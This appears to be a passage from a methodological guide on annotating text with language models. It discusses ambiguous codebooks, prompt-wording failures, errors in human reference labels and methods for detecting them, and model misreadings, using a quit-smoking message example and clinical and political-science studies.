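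Political scientists face the same problem with the word "protest". *Codebook LLMs* (2024) compares several projects that count protests. One dataset, on political violence in Pakistan, leaves out all non-violent protests. Another, on conflict around elections, includes resignations and complaints by elites, which the widely used CAMEO coding scheme excludes. According to *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), written definitions of protest run from around 40 words to more than 700, and analysts who use language models are tempted to skip defining it at all. A model will answer "Is this a protest?" even when the prompt gives no definition, and the analyst may never find out which definition it used.

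Disagreement between human coders is a good clue that the codebook needs work. Nakamura and colleagues called a text clear if two human coders agreed on it and ambiguous if they did not, then compared each model with a third coder. The models' disagreements with that coder were concentrated in the ambiguous texts, where the models also disagreed more with one another. This suggests that the disagreements were not just one model's mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the codebook or the text itself was unclear.

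*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) includes one problem of each kind. Two people used a five-level scale to compare a language model's answers with its earlier ones. They agreed on only 68% of the answers (kappa 0.54) and could not reliably tell a partial correction from an unchanged or worse answer. The researchers blamed the scale and based their figures on a two-way distinction instead. The other problem was only the wording of a label. "No regression" was supposed to mean that the original answer was already correct, but it could also be read as saying that performance had not got worse, so the researchers renamed it "already correct".

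Cheng and colleagues tested guidelines and prompt format separately. In the October 2025 version of their study, research assistants independently labelled a sample, discussed their disagreements on recorded calls, rewrote the guidelines and tried again on new items, until they agreed well enough on a fresh sample at the first attempt. GPT-4o then labelled the texts using either these refined guidelines or "one-shot" guidelines, which the researchers had adapted from earlier work without this process. The refined guidelines raised agreement (kappa) by 0.1 to 0.5 on all six tasks. The largest gains were on two tasks about customer-service conversations, where kappa was below 0.1 with the one-shot guidelines.

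The comparison favours the refined guidelines, because the assistants who developed them also used them to make the reference labels. A model that followed the one-shot guidelines perfectly would still lose points wherever those guidelines defined a category differently from the refined ones. Cheng and colleagues chose this design deliberately and treated the refined guidelines as the official definition of each category. The gains are good evidence that the refined guidelines conveyed more of what the assistants meant, but much weaker evidence that the refined definitions were better. Plenty of disagreement also remained on the harder tasks. When GPT-4o sorted customer messages by intention using the refined guidelines, kappa was only 0.335.

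To test the format, the researchers moved the same guidelines, word for word, between the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and the user prompt (the request itself). They tried both positions with a plain prompt, with an assigned persona and with a request to reason step by step. Four models used these prompts to sort business proposals into six categories. Each model's best score came with the guidelines in the system prompt, but the lead over its best user-prompt score was only 0.002 to 0.036 in kappa, and the effect of position was not statistically significant. Scores were higher with the system prompt in six of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style, and with the user prompt in the other six. Cheng and colleagues still recommend the system prompt as a default. Moving the guidelines there is easy, but a team with an unclear rule should spend its time clarifying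 the rule.

### Rules that change as people read

People often discover what they want by looking at examples, even though they would ideally settle their rules before labelling starts. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers grade a model's output as good or bad. The model had to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. Five developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. The researchers called this "criteria drift".

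Some of the drift filled gaps in the original criteria. All the participants had a rule against hashtags in the output, which had seemed clear until they saw outputs it didn't clearly allow or forbid. One participant meant that the model should not extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another accepted "Nike" without the symbol. An automatic check for the symbol matched the second person's grades but not the first's.

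Other changes look more like lowering standards. Two participants first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns. They may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or just got used to what the model produced.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that both people and models refined and added criteria after seeing outputs. The paper leaves open how much of this was a genuine change of standards and how much was a reaction to those particular outputs. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, because each new batch of outputs can change them. Their participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, though, so the study can't show what would happen over weeks of work.

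A labelling team risks rewriting a rule to suit the model and then recording the old disagreements as wording failures. One safeguard is to justify every new rule by the research question. For example, if a single puff often leads to a full relapse, the team has good reason to count puffs even when the model keeps missing them.

### Testing for a wording failure

One test is to give the prompt to someone who has never worked on the project, without the codebook or a briefing, and have them label the disputed messages mixed in with some easy ones. If they answer no to the two puffs, as the model did, the prompt is probably at fault. The team then gives them the codebook. If they now answer yes, the prompt fails to convey the codebook's rule, and editing the prompt will fix it. If they still answer no, or can't decide, the researchers need to settle the rule.

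A right answer from the newcomer is weaker evidence than a wrong one, because people fill in missing rules too. Asking the newcomer which words in the prompt decided the label helps expose a lucky guess. The newcomer should also come from outside the speciality, because a neurosurgeon might well read "intraoperative complication" as Sales and colleagues meant it, and so label correctly from a prompt that would confuse other people.

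Errors that cluster around one rule are another sign of a faulty prompt. At Bayer, Vieira-Vieira and colleagues extracted 44 kinds of information from each report and scored each kind separately. Sometimes the model found the right passage but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The researchers traced most of these errors to subtle details in the instructions for particular items, and rewrote those instructions with domain experts. But a cluster can have other causes. Even with the final prompt, only 32.5% of the anaesthesia methods the model gave were correct, probably because the reports recorded anaesthesia inconsistently.

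The most informative test is a targeted rewrite of the prompt, as long as the team tries it on cases it didn't use to write the new rule. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice* advises fixing one deficiency per revision, which makes it easier to see what each edit did. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* warns against using the held-out set for this, so a team can instead divide its development set, reading one part to find faults and testing repairs on the other.

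The neurosurgery study shows why the choice of test cases matters. Sales and colleagues revised their definitions after the model made errors on ten patients, then tested the new definitions on the same ten. None had an intraoperative complication by the surgeons' standard, so a prompt that made the model answer "no" every time would also have scored ten out of ten. The new definition of a complication stopped the false alarms, but the test could not show whether the model would catch a real one. The Bayer team had better evidence because it also tested its prompts on new reports. The average F1 score across 28 kinds of information was 98.8% on the 205 reports used to revise the prompts and 97.0% on 39 new ones, although for the new reports the team combined the model's answers with values already in a company database.

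Adding more rules to the prompt isn't a safe fix either. Yang and colleagues found that stating every requirement did not consistently help, because requirements can conflict and models can't reliably follow a long list of them.

Rewriting a prompt sometimes doesn't change the model's labels. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the criterion a model used to judge a chatbot's reply in 1,000 health conversations. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for one chatbot's replies and 32.2% for another's. Another language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been flawed, but the researchers checked them by hand, and flaws probably don't explain such a large shortfall. A labelling team can reverse a disputed rule in the same way. If the model still gives the same label, rewording the rule further probably won't help.

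### Errors in a radiotherapy prompt

Blaming the prompt without a retest is often guesswork. Hoxha, Savjani and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 read doctors' notes and name the body part due for treatment, in *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*. They refined the prompt over 20 rounds on 100 notes and revised it again after 55 more. On 52 new notes, the model named the site correctly in 44 and partly correctly in eight, judged against the treatment each patient later received.

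In two of the eight errors, the model added lymph nodes when the treatment covered only the prostate or the area where it had been. The prompt included an instruction to report nodes "ONLY IF they are being treated". The researchers think this wording may have forced the model to choose, with no way to report uncertainty. That is plausible, but the instruction does state the right rule. They could have tested the idea by adding an "unclear" option and rerunning the two notes.

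The other errors had little to do with the prompt's wording. In one case, the model and both human readers listed the prostate, which was removed from the plan after a biopsy came back negative. The note was written before that change, so no prompt could have extracted it. In another, all three missed that the doctors would treat the lymph nodes as well as a rectal tumour. At least one of the human readers shared four of the model's eight errors.

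Several of these cases required judgement. One of the two readers, an oncologist who reported relying on clinical expertise when a note was ambiguous, got 49 of the 52 sites fully right, while the other, a medical physicist, got 43. Some of the oncologist's knowledge, such as when doctors normally treat nearby nodes, could probably go into the prompt, but the oncologist would have to spell it out first.

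### Two puffs, from fault to retest

In the smoking team's case, a newcomer who sees only the first prompt, "Has the writer smoked a cigarette since quitting?", answers no for the writer who took two puffs, as the model did. After reading the codebook, the newcomer answers yes, so the team only has to edit the prompt.

The second version reads, "Has the writer done any smoking since quitting, even one puff?" The team tries it on the original message and on four others from the held-out part of the development set. Two of these describe smoking less than a whole cigarette, one mentions puffs without any smoking, and one describes a plain relapse that the old prompt already got right.

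| Message | Right label | First prompt | Second prompt | Third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Had two puffs last night." | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Took a drag off Dave's." | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Smoked half of one and binned the rest." | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Two puffs on the inhaler and the craving passed." | no | no | yes | no |
| "Bought a pack and smoked the lot." | yes | yes | yes | yes |

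The second prompt corrects the original error and the errors on both similar messages, which is good evidence that the wording was at fault. But the model now mistakes the use of a nicotine inhaler, a smoke-free aid for quitting, for smoking. This is a misreading, since using an inhaler isn't smoking under either rule, but the word "puff" in the new prompt probably triggered it. The third version adds the sentence "Using a nicotine inhaler does not count as smoking."

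The inhaler message can't show that the third prompt works in general, because the team wrote the new sentence after seeing that message. The team needs to test the prompt on other messages about inhalers and more messages about partial cigarettes. To catch occasional new errors, the usual rerun of the development set also has to include enough messages that the first prompt labelled correctly. If 50 such messages all keep their correct labels, the true rate of new errors could still be as high as about 6%.

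## When the human label is wrong

Correcting a wrong reference label, such as the yes on "Day 12, still haven't touched one", takes seconds. Finding out how the mistake happened takes longer, but the team then knows which other labels to check.

### How people get labels wrong

Sometimes a labeller understands both the text and the rule but still records the wrong answer, for example through a misclick or an arithmetic mistake. In *Beyond human gold standards*, Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025) had reviewers use abstracts to record the number of patients in each of 1,020 rheumatology trials. Some abstracts gave only the size of each treatment group, so the reviewers had to add the numbers up. Individual reviewers' accuracy was 23 percentage points lower on these abstracts. Two people reviewed each abstract and a third settled their disagreements, which removed most of the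 mistakes, but the final labels were still less accurate where the reviewers had to do a calculation (97%) than elsewhere (99.9%).

A labeller can also overlook the words that decide the label. Someone skimming a 400-word post about a wedding may miss the cigar in the last line and answer no. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes this problem in DeFacto, a dataset in which people had marked and explained factual inconsistencies. The annotators had often missed errors, so a model scored worse for finding one of the missing errors than for overlooking it. The researchers therefore had a language model suggest further errors and people review each suggestion.

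Other labels are wrong because the labeller doesn't know enough about the subject. Nicotine patches come in strengths such as 21 milligrams, so someone in a quit-smoking group might write "Back on the 21s since Monday." A labeller who has never heard of the patches could easily take this for a return to cigarettes. Rereading the message wouldn't help, and a second labeller with the same gap would confirm the mistake. In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026), medical students and doctors labelled 400 German radiology reports, with two people labelling each report. A senior oncologist decided the cases where the two labels differed. Matching labels became the reference without further checks, even if both labellers had misunderstood the report in the same way.

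Some labellers apply a different version of the rule. If the smoking team started work before deciding that vaping counts, some "no" labels that were correct when assigned are now wrong. Projects that merge older datasets face the same problem. Mistica, Haylock and colleagues (2024), in *A natural language model to automate scoring of autobiographical memories*, combined written memories from several studies. One study had told participants not to use events from the past week, while the others ruled out only events from the same day. An event from three days earlier therefore counted as no memory in that study's dataset but as a valid memory in the others.

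The rule can also vary within a single project. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals* (Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues, 2026), master's students recorded which of 13 open-science practices each of 303 articles followed. A language model then labelled the same articles, and an expert who checked a subset of the results found human errors in 21 of 66 articles for data sharing, 10 of 60 for reporting guidelines and 10 of 55 for registration. Many of the data-sharing corrections came from different ideas of what counts as sharing rather than from oversight. In the real smoking project, Rahman and colleagues similarly found that many corrections involved messages with two intents. Messages that opened with "good morning" and then encouraged someone belonged under "support", but some assistants had filed them under "greetings".

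An annotator who misunderstands a rule makes the same error every time the situation comes up, so finding one of these errors makes the others much easier to find. Finding a misclick gives little help in finding the next, because misclicks are scattered.

### Why label errors matter more as models improve

Suppose the smoking team labels 1,000 messages yes or no, 5% of its reference labels are wrong, and the model labels 90% of the messages correctly. Suppose also that the two sets of errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to fail on a message that people mislabelled than on any other.

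The reference is wrong on 50 messages. The model gets 90% of these right, which produces 45 disagreements where the human label is wrong. On the other five, the model is also wrong, and because there are only two labels, it agrees with the reference. The reference is right on the remaining 950 messages, and the model gets 10% of them wrong, which produces 95 more disagreements. Label errors therefore account for 45 of 140 disagreements, or about 32%.

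Now suppose the team switches to a model that is right 98% of the time. It is right on 49 of the 50 mislabelled messages and wrong on 19 of the other 950, so it disagrees with the labels on 68 messages. Label errors now account for 49 of those disagreements, or about 72%.

In general, if *a* is the model's true accuracy and *e* is the share of reference labels that are wrong, then

share of disagreements due to label errors = *ae* / (*ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)).

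Label errors among the disagreements rise only from 45 with the weaker model to 49 with the stronger one, but their share grows because the model's own mistakes fall from 95 to 19. The share passes one half once the model makes fewer mistakes than the people who wrote the reference labels. A team that always blamed the model would be right about two-thirds of the time with the weaker model, but only a little over a quarter of the time with the stronger one.

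The wrong labels also limit the score a model can reach. A perfect model would agree with the reference on only 95% of messages, and the stronger model agrees on 93.2%. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which relabelled part of the ImageNet photograph collection, argues that noisy benchmarks were defensible only while models performed far worse than people.

Label error rates can be higher than 5%. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that between 6% and 21% of the labels in several existing datasets were wrong. If 10% of the smoking team's labels were wrong, label errors would make up half of the disagreements even for the weaker model.

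It is less realistic to assume that people and models make mistakes independently, because a confusing message can mislead both. If the weaker model also failed on half of the 50 mislabelled messages, the share of disagreements caused by label errors would fall from 32% to 25%. But if ten of the stronger model's 20 mistakes fell on mislabelled messages, its share would rise from 72% to 80%.

### Who was right when experts looked again

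The calculation requires the true error rates, which nobody knows in advance. Several teams have instead asked experts to decide which label was right in actual disagreements.

In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate 128 studies of PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals, for eight kinds of bias. The model received the same guidance as two human reviewers, along with the passages the reviewers had picked out. An expert then judged the 85 cases in which the model and the reviewers disagreed, with one rating the risk low or probably low and the other rating it high or probably high.

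The table compares this review with four others. Passweg and colleagues' labels recorded where a cancer had spread and how it had responded to treatment. Mistica and colleagues used a trained version of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to sort memories into five types, such as single events and repeated ones.

| Task | Model | Reviewer | Blinding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit-smoking messages (Rahman and colleagues) | Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | One domain expert | Expert did not see the model's label | Human wrong 39%, model wrong 55%, both wrong 6% (test set) |
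| Bias in environmental-health studies (Adam and colleagues) | GPT-5-mini | One subject expert | None; expert saw both justifications | Of 85: human upheld 47%, model upheld 31%, in between 22% |
| German oncology reports (Passweg and colleagues) | gpt-oss:120b | Two senior oncologists | Reviewers did not know the source of a label | Reference upheld in 48 of 64 (spread) and 50 of 64 (response) |
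| Autobiographical memories (Mistica and colleagues) | BERT, fine-tuned | One main annotator; a second rescored a large subset | Annotator saw both labels but not their sources | Of 826: model right 64%, human right 31%, neither 5% |
| Arguments about the minimum wage (*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*) | GPT-4o and o3-mini | The study's authors | None described | GPT-4o, of 31: human wrong 13, model wrong 17, both wrong 1. o3-mini, of 35: human wrong 10, model wrong 21, both wrong 4 |

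The human label was wrong in 22% (treatment response) to 69% (memories) of the disagreements. This share varies partly because it depends on how often the model is wrong compared with the reference. In the oncology study, the model matched the reference on 97.6% of the labels for the cancer's spread. The reference was still right in three-quarters of the disagreements, because its errors were even rarer than the model's.

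In Rahman and colleagues' project, the share of disagreements in which the human label was wrong varied widely, even with the same model and labellers. On the messages used to train the model, it disagreed with the human labels only 0.7% of the time, and the human label was wrong in 70% of those cases. On the test messages, the human label was wrong in 45% of disagreements. The model had learned to reproduce nearly all of the training labels, so the few it still disagreed with were unusually likely to be mistakes.

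Training can also hide label errors. If most assistants filed encouraging messages that opened with "good morning" under "greetings", a model trained on their labels would probably learn to do the same. It would agree with the wrong labels, and a review of disagreements would miss them. A model that works only from a written prompt has less opportunity to learn these errors.

The teams also selected their cases differently. Mistica and colleagues sampled up to 250 disagreements for each type of memory, which gives rare types more weight than they have in the full dataset. The expert in Adam and colleagues' study did not judge the 272 milder differences, such as "low" against "probably low". Including them could have changed the percentages a great deal, because they outnumbered the judged cases three to one.

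The studies also gave reviewers different options. Adam and colleagues' expert could choose a rating between the human's and the model's, which is impossible when the only labels are yes and no. Mistica and colleagues' annotators first chose between the human label and the model's, and could name a third only after rejecting both. This may have kept the "neither" figure low. The oncology results show how often reviewers upheld the reference, but not how often the model was right when they rejected it.

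The blinded reviews are better evidence of whether the model or the human label was right. The model's justifications could have swayed Adam and colleagues' expert. Rahman and colleagues' expert did not see the model's answers but reviewed only disputed messages, so they had some reason to expect mistakes.

Pooling these percentages would give a number that depends mainly on which studies were included, because the rates vary too much even within one study. Adam and colleagues' expert sided with the human reviewers in all six disputes over whether researchers' knowledge of the study groups could have biased the results, but in none of the four over conflicts of interest. The 31 disputes over selection bias split almost evenly, with 11 for the human rating, 10 for the model's and 10 in between. The smoking team would have to review a sample of its own disagreements to learn its rate.

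### Finding wrong labels without rereading everything

A single model's disagreement is weak evidence of a label error, especially if the model is weak. The evidence is stronger when several models give the same answer and it differs from the human label. Courvoisier and colleagues had eight small open models record the number of patients in each trial and whether the trial tested a drug. If at least four models gave the same answer and it differed from the human reference, another reviewer rechecked the abstract and could see the models' justifications. They called the corrected reference a "platinum standard".

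The reviewer rechecked 88 drug labels because models disagreed with them, and changed 38. Of the 45 patient-number labels rechecked for the same reason, the reviewer changed 18. Measured against the platinum standard, the original human labels were 96.3% accurate for drugs and 98.3% accurate for patient numbers. The true figures could be lower, because nobody rechecked abstracts where fewer than four models disagreed with the human label.

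Of the 38 corrections, 37 changed "drug" to "not a drug". Random mistakes would probably have gone in both directions, so the original reviewers may have shared too broad an idea of what counts as a drug. A team that found this pattern should recheck its other "drug" labels, including those that matched the models' answers.

The two original reviewers had disagreed on the vast majority of the cases that the models flagged. Recording such disagreements is an easy way to find doubtful labels, and it doesn't require a model.

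Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a model's probabilities instead of a vote. The smoking team could apply it as follows:

1. Divide the labelled messages into five parts. Train a classifier on four of them and have it estimate the probability of yes and no for each message in the fifth. Repeat until every message has an estimate from a classifier that never saw its label.
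2. Average the probability of "no" over all messages that people labelled no, and the probability of "yes" over all messages that people labelled yes. Suppose the averages are 0.9 and 0.7.
3. Flag a message if the probability of the opposite label is above that label's average. A message labelled yes is suspect if the classifier gives "no" a probability of 0.96. A message labelled no is suspect if "yes" gets 0.75.

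A separate average for each label matters because a classifier may be less sure on one label than on the other. A fixed cut-off of 0.9 would have missed the second message. But the classifier learns from the same human labels it is checking, so it can learn a consistent mistake and fail to flag it.

Confidence is also useful when the models have had no training on the labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* found that more than two-thirds of the labels that language models rejected with over 95% confidence were wrong. The rest were correct, so even at that level a person should check the label before changing it.

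Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks using the responses of 114 models. On most questions, stronger models are more likely to match the key. If the key is wrong, stronger models become less likely to match it, because they more often give the correct answer. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, describes this with the formula

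P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)).

P is the probability that a model matches the key, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. As ability increases, P runs from c, the chance that a very weak model matches the key, to d, the chance that an extremely strong one does. Land and Bikel fitted the curve for P to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. A key is more suspicious the better the second fit is compared with the first.

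GPT-5.4 combined the verdicts of several strong models and judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious keys wrong, so this figure partly measures whether strong models agree with one another. A simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the key, did nearly as well at 91.5%. Counting rejections by all the models gave only 73.5%. A team with a few strong models would probably gain little by adding many weak ones.

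Some of the wrong keys came from mechanical labelling rules. In one question about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other wrong keys were old mistakes that later benchmarks had copied, and some questions had no single best answer. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* also found copied errors in datasets derived from ImageNet, at 1.7 to 5.8 times the original rate. Teams that borrow labels from an earlier project should therefore check a sample before using them.

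Models can reduce human checking, but they may also end up writing the reference labels. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) checked two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. In each dataset, about 42% of the reference translations were wrong. Some had simple faults such as mismatched brackets, but most were valid formulas that misrepresented the sentence. The paper also tested a method in which a language model judges the formulas, proposes replacements and directs people to the doubtful cases. This method reached 90% accuracy after people had reviewed less than 20% of the items, whereas unguided review would have needed more than 76%.

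Better-aimed human review alone can't account for the saving. In FOLIO, 57.5% of the formulas were correct at the start, so correcting a fifth of the items by hand could raise this to 77.5% at most. The rest of the improvement must come from the model's replacements. These may be acceptable for building a dataset, but they make a poor reference for testing the same model. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* warns that judging labels by whether models agree can build the models' own biases into the reference.

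### Correcting the labels and reporting the scores

The reviewer should correct a label based on the text, not by copying the model's answer. Rahman and colleagues' expert worked this way and changed 1,077 labels. The reviewer should also record the type of error for each change, because the type determines what to do next.

Retraining labellers is most useful when they have misunderstood a rule, and corrected examples from their own work make good training material. It won't do much about misclicks, which need double labelling or a better form. If labellers keep adding numbers wrongly, they can enter the figures for each group and let a program add them. Messages that need special knowledge, such as the one about the 21s, should go to someone who has it.

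Sometimes it's easier to change the task. Rahman and colleagues' assistants struggled with the rules for which intent takes priority. A team with the same problem could ask labellers to mark every intent in a message and have a program apply those rules.

If a correction changes or clarifies a rule, the team has to relabel everything the rule affects, not just the disagreements. For the vaping rule, that means searching all the labelled messages for mentions of vapes, e-cigarettes and brand names. Adam and colleagues did not recalculate their scores after the expert's review, because the expert had not re-evaluated the milder differences.

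The team should then report the model's score on both the original and the corrected labels. In the smoking table, suppose two of the four messages that people marked yes and the model marked no turn out to be mislabeled. Correcting them raises agreement from 92% to 94% and kappa from 0.56 to 0.63. Reporting only the corrected scores would make it look as if the model had improved, when only the labels changed.

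The difference can be much larger. One of Rahman and colleagues' models had an average F1 score of 0.80 on the original test labels and 0.88 on the corrected ones. A new version trained on corrected labels did no better, scoring 0.86 on the corrected test set. The expert had changed only 102 training labels, compared with 387 in the test set, so the new version had few corrections to learn from.

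In the oncology study, correcting the reference labels changed the conclusion. Passweg and colleagues had decided in advance to count a model as no worse than people if its accuracy was at most five percentage points lower, allowing for statistical uncertainty. On treatment response, gpt-oss:120b scored 78.3% and the human labellers 86.0%, so the model failed. It passed after the oncologists changed 14 of the 300 reference labels.

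The original comparison favoured the human labellers, because any mistake they shared was counted as correct. The revised one favoured the model, because the oncologists reviewed only the cases where it had been marked wrong. Readers therefore need both scores and an account of which labels the team reviewed.

Wrong labels can also hide differences between models. On FOLIO's original labels, Gemma 4 31B scored 50.9%, GPT-4o-mini 48.4% and Qwen3-30B 47.5%. On the corrected labels, they scored 74.2%, 61.5% and 58.5%, and the gap between the best and worst grew from about three points to nearly 16. The models also received corrected lists of logical symbols in the second test, which may account for some of the gain.

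Correcting labels can also lower a model's score, because answers that matched a wrong label no longer count as correct. Land and Bikel found that one model, built to judge the quality of other models' answers, matched the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. The model may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

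## When the model misreads the text

Once the team has corrected its labels and its prompt, some disagreements will remain because the model misread the text. The fix depends on the cause of the misreading. Shortening the text may help if the model skipped a sentence, but an unfamiliar term such as "the 21s" needs a definition.

### Where a reading can fail

The model first has to find the words that decide the label. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (de Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could identify conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure in records from a Brazilian university hospital. One record gave both the Portuguese name for high blood pressure and its abbreviation, "HAS", and the prompt listed the term. Three of the five models still missed the condition. The length of the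 records may have contributed, because each one combined a patient's notes, about eight per patient in cardiology.

The model also has to work out whom a statement is about and what it negates. The Brazilian researchers list this as a common source of false positives, and give the example of a patient who denies any family history of heart disease but says that a grandfather had a heart attack. A model that records the heart attack as the patient's own has misread the sentence. If it records a family history, the codebook may be at fault, since the right label depends on whether the definition of family history includes grandfathers.

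The models sometimes failed to infer diabetes when the notes only implied it through regular use of metformin, a diabetes drug. In one record, the patient denied having diabetes, but the notes also mentioned metformin and a blood test result consistent with the disease. Three models answered yes, matching the reference, and two answered no. Those two may have missed the inference, or they may not have been told to give priority to positive findings when a patient's notes conflicted, as the human reviewers did. The paper's description of the prompt doesn't mention that rule. In the multiple sclerosis study, by contrast, inferring a symptom from a drug counted as an error.

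Models can also misread specialist terms. In *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes*, Huang, Nezafati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3-70B fill in forms from descriptions of surgically removed bowel tumours. In one case, the model confused the tumour's size with the radial margin, which is the distance from the tumour to the outer cut edge of the tissue.

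Finally, a model can read the text correctly but misapply the rule. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Elicitation with Large Language Models for Interpretable Cancer Stage Identification*, describe a model that correctly read the size of a breast tumour as 5.2 cm and knew that the boundary between two stages was 5 cm, but still put the tumour in the stage for those "not more than 5 cm". This error belongs here, although it isn't strictly a reading error, because the rule was clear and the reference label was right.

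### Testing the "ten bucks" message

The smoking team's model answered yes to "My brother bet I'd cave by Friday. He owes me ten bucks", although the writer had won the bet. Factual questions about the message, each sent as a separate request, can help show which step failed. Suppose the model gives these answers:

| Question | What it tests | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes money to whom? | reference | the brother owes the writer | the brother owes the writer |
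| What does "cave" mean here? | vocabulary | give in and smoke | give in and smoke |
| Who won the bet? | inference | the writer | the brother |
| Someone bet that the writer would smoke, and lost. Did the writer smoke? | applying the rule | no | no |

The model correctly identifies who owes the money and what "cave" means, but it concludes that the brother won, so the error is probably in the inference. Right answers are weaker evidence than wrong ones here, because a direct question can lead a model to take a step it skipped while labelling.

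To test whether the model can find the relevant passage, the team gives it that passage alone. This only helps with longer texts, so suppose the two-sentence message came at the end of a long post about the brother's new job. If the model mislabelled the full post but labelled the two sentences correctly, the rest of the post probably caused the error. The excerpt still has to include enough context, because nobody could tell from the second sentence alone why the brother owes money.

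Another test changes one detail of the text and keeps the labelling prompt the same. In "My brother bet I'd cave by Friday. I owe him ten bucks", the writer lost the bet by caving, so the right label is yes. If the model still answers yes when the second sentence becomes "He owes me ten bucks", it is probably reacting to the mention of caving and ignoring who pays. Replacing "cave" with "smoke" tests whether the model misread the slang. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives a good set of such variations from political news. Under its codebook, an activist who announces a hunger strike is making a threat, one who holds it is protesting, and one who ends it is yielding, so changing the verb should change the label each time.

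The team should also repeat the original run, perhaps ten times. If three of the ten answers are right, the model already gets the message right about 30% of the time with the original prompt, so one right answer from a revised prompt is weak evidence that the revision helped.

Many studies set the model's randomness to zero, which makes repeated answers nearly identical even when the model was close to choosing another label. Changing an irrelevant detail can expose these cases. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the codebook's entries without changing any definitions, four small open models changed 21.2% of their labels on a set of 312 texts.

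The team can also give the same prompt to a stronger model. If that model labels both versions of the bet correctly, the first model was probably the problem, and the team can switch to the stronger one. The result is harder to interpret when a rule may be missing from the prompt, because a stronger model may guess the rule.

If several models make the same mistake, the codebook may be at fault. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, had Llama 3.3-70B and Gemma 4 31B sort reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. Both models had trouble telling "assassination" from "other". The codebook defined assassination as deliberate targeting, but it also applied the label whenever a body was found with bullet wounds, even if nothing suggested that the killers had singled out the victim. Judged by the definition alone, the models' errors could look like misreading. Tai and Li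 tightened the rule about bullet wounds and the definition of "other". On new reports, the F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 with Llama and by 0.05 with Gemma.

Not every revision that helped one model helped the other. In a second codebook, about who takes credit for the results of EU summits, a revision based on Gemma's errors raised Gemma's F1 for one label by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029.

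### Errors in cancer reports

Lee and colleagues sorted their model's errors by cause, which gives a rough idea of how often each step fails. The model was Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, and its task was to read the stage of a breast tumour from the pathology report. The researchers compared different ways of supplying the staging rules, in pairs, and reviewed the errors that one method in a pair made and the other did not. There were 208 of these:

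- The model got a number wrong (115), as with the 5.2 cm tumour.
- It missed or misread a fact (43). One report gave the stage outright as "pT4b", but the model worked out a lower stage from the tumour's size.
- It used a wrong medical rule (28). For a patient with tumours of 3.6 cm and 2.5 cm, it added the two sizes together and chose the stage for tumours over 5 cm.
- It drew some other wrong conclusion from the right facts (16).
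- The reference label contradicted the report (5).
- The report contained too little information to decide (1).

The last two causes look very rare, but the researchers probably missed most cases because they left out errors that both methods in a pair made. A wrong reference label usually counts against both methods. The numerical errors may also not be typical of newer models, which rarely have trouble comparing 5.2 with 5.

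Locating bowel tumours required harder reasoning. In one of Huang and colleagues' cases, the surgeon had removed 27 cm of bowel, made up of the caecum (the pouch where the large intestine begins) and the ascending colon above it. The tumour was 15 cm from the caecal end. The caecum could take up at most 9 cm, so the tumour had to be in the ascending colon. Llama 3.3-70B picked out the relevant text but gave the wrong site. The researchers suspect that a mention of a hole in the caecum misled the model, and that it was weak at this kind of spatial reasoning.

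They then had the model review its own answers repeatedly, checking them against the text, one another and reference material. The reviews never corrected the tumour's site, because the model made the same mistake each time, but in another report a review fixed the confusion over the radial margin. Across eight categories of information from 217 reports, the average F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.91. The researchers left out cases where the reference contradicted the description or was too vague, so the scores don't cover some of the hardest reports.

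### When better prompts don't help

When a revised prompt doesn't help, researchers can blame the model only if the revision fixed what was wrong with the original. They sometimes overlook this condition. For example, if a prompt asks about "a cigarette", adding "This question is extremely important" won't make the model count two puffs. That failure would show only that emphasis doesn't help, because the faulty wording hasn't changed.

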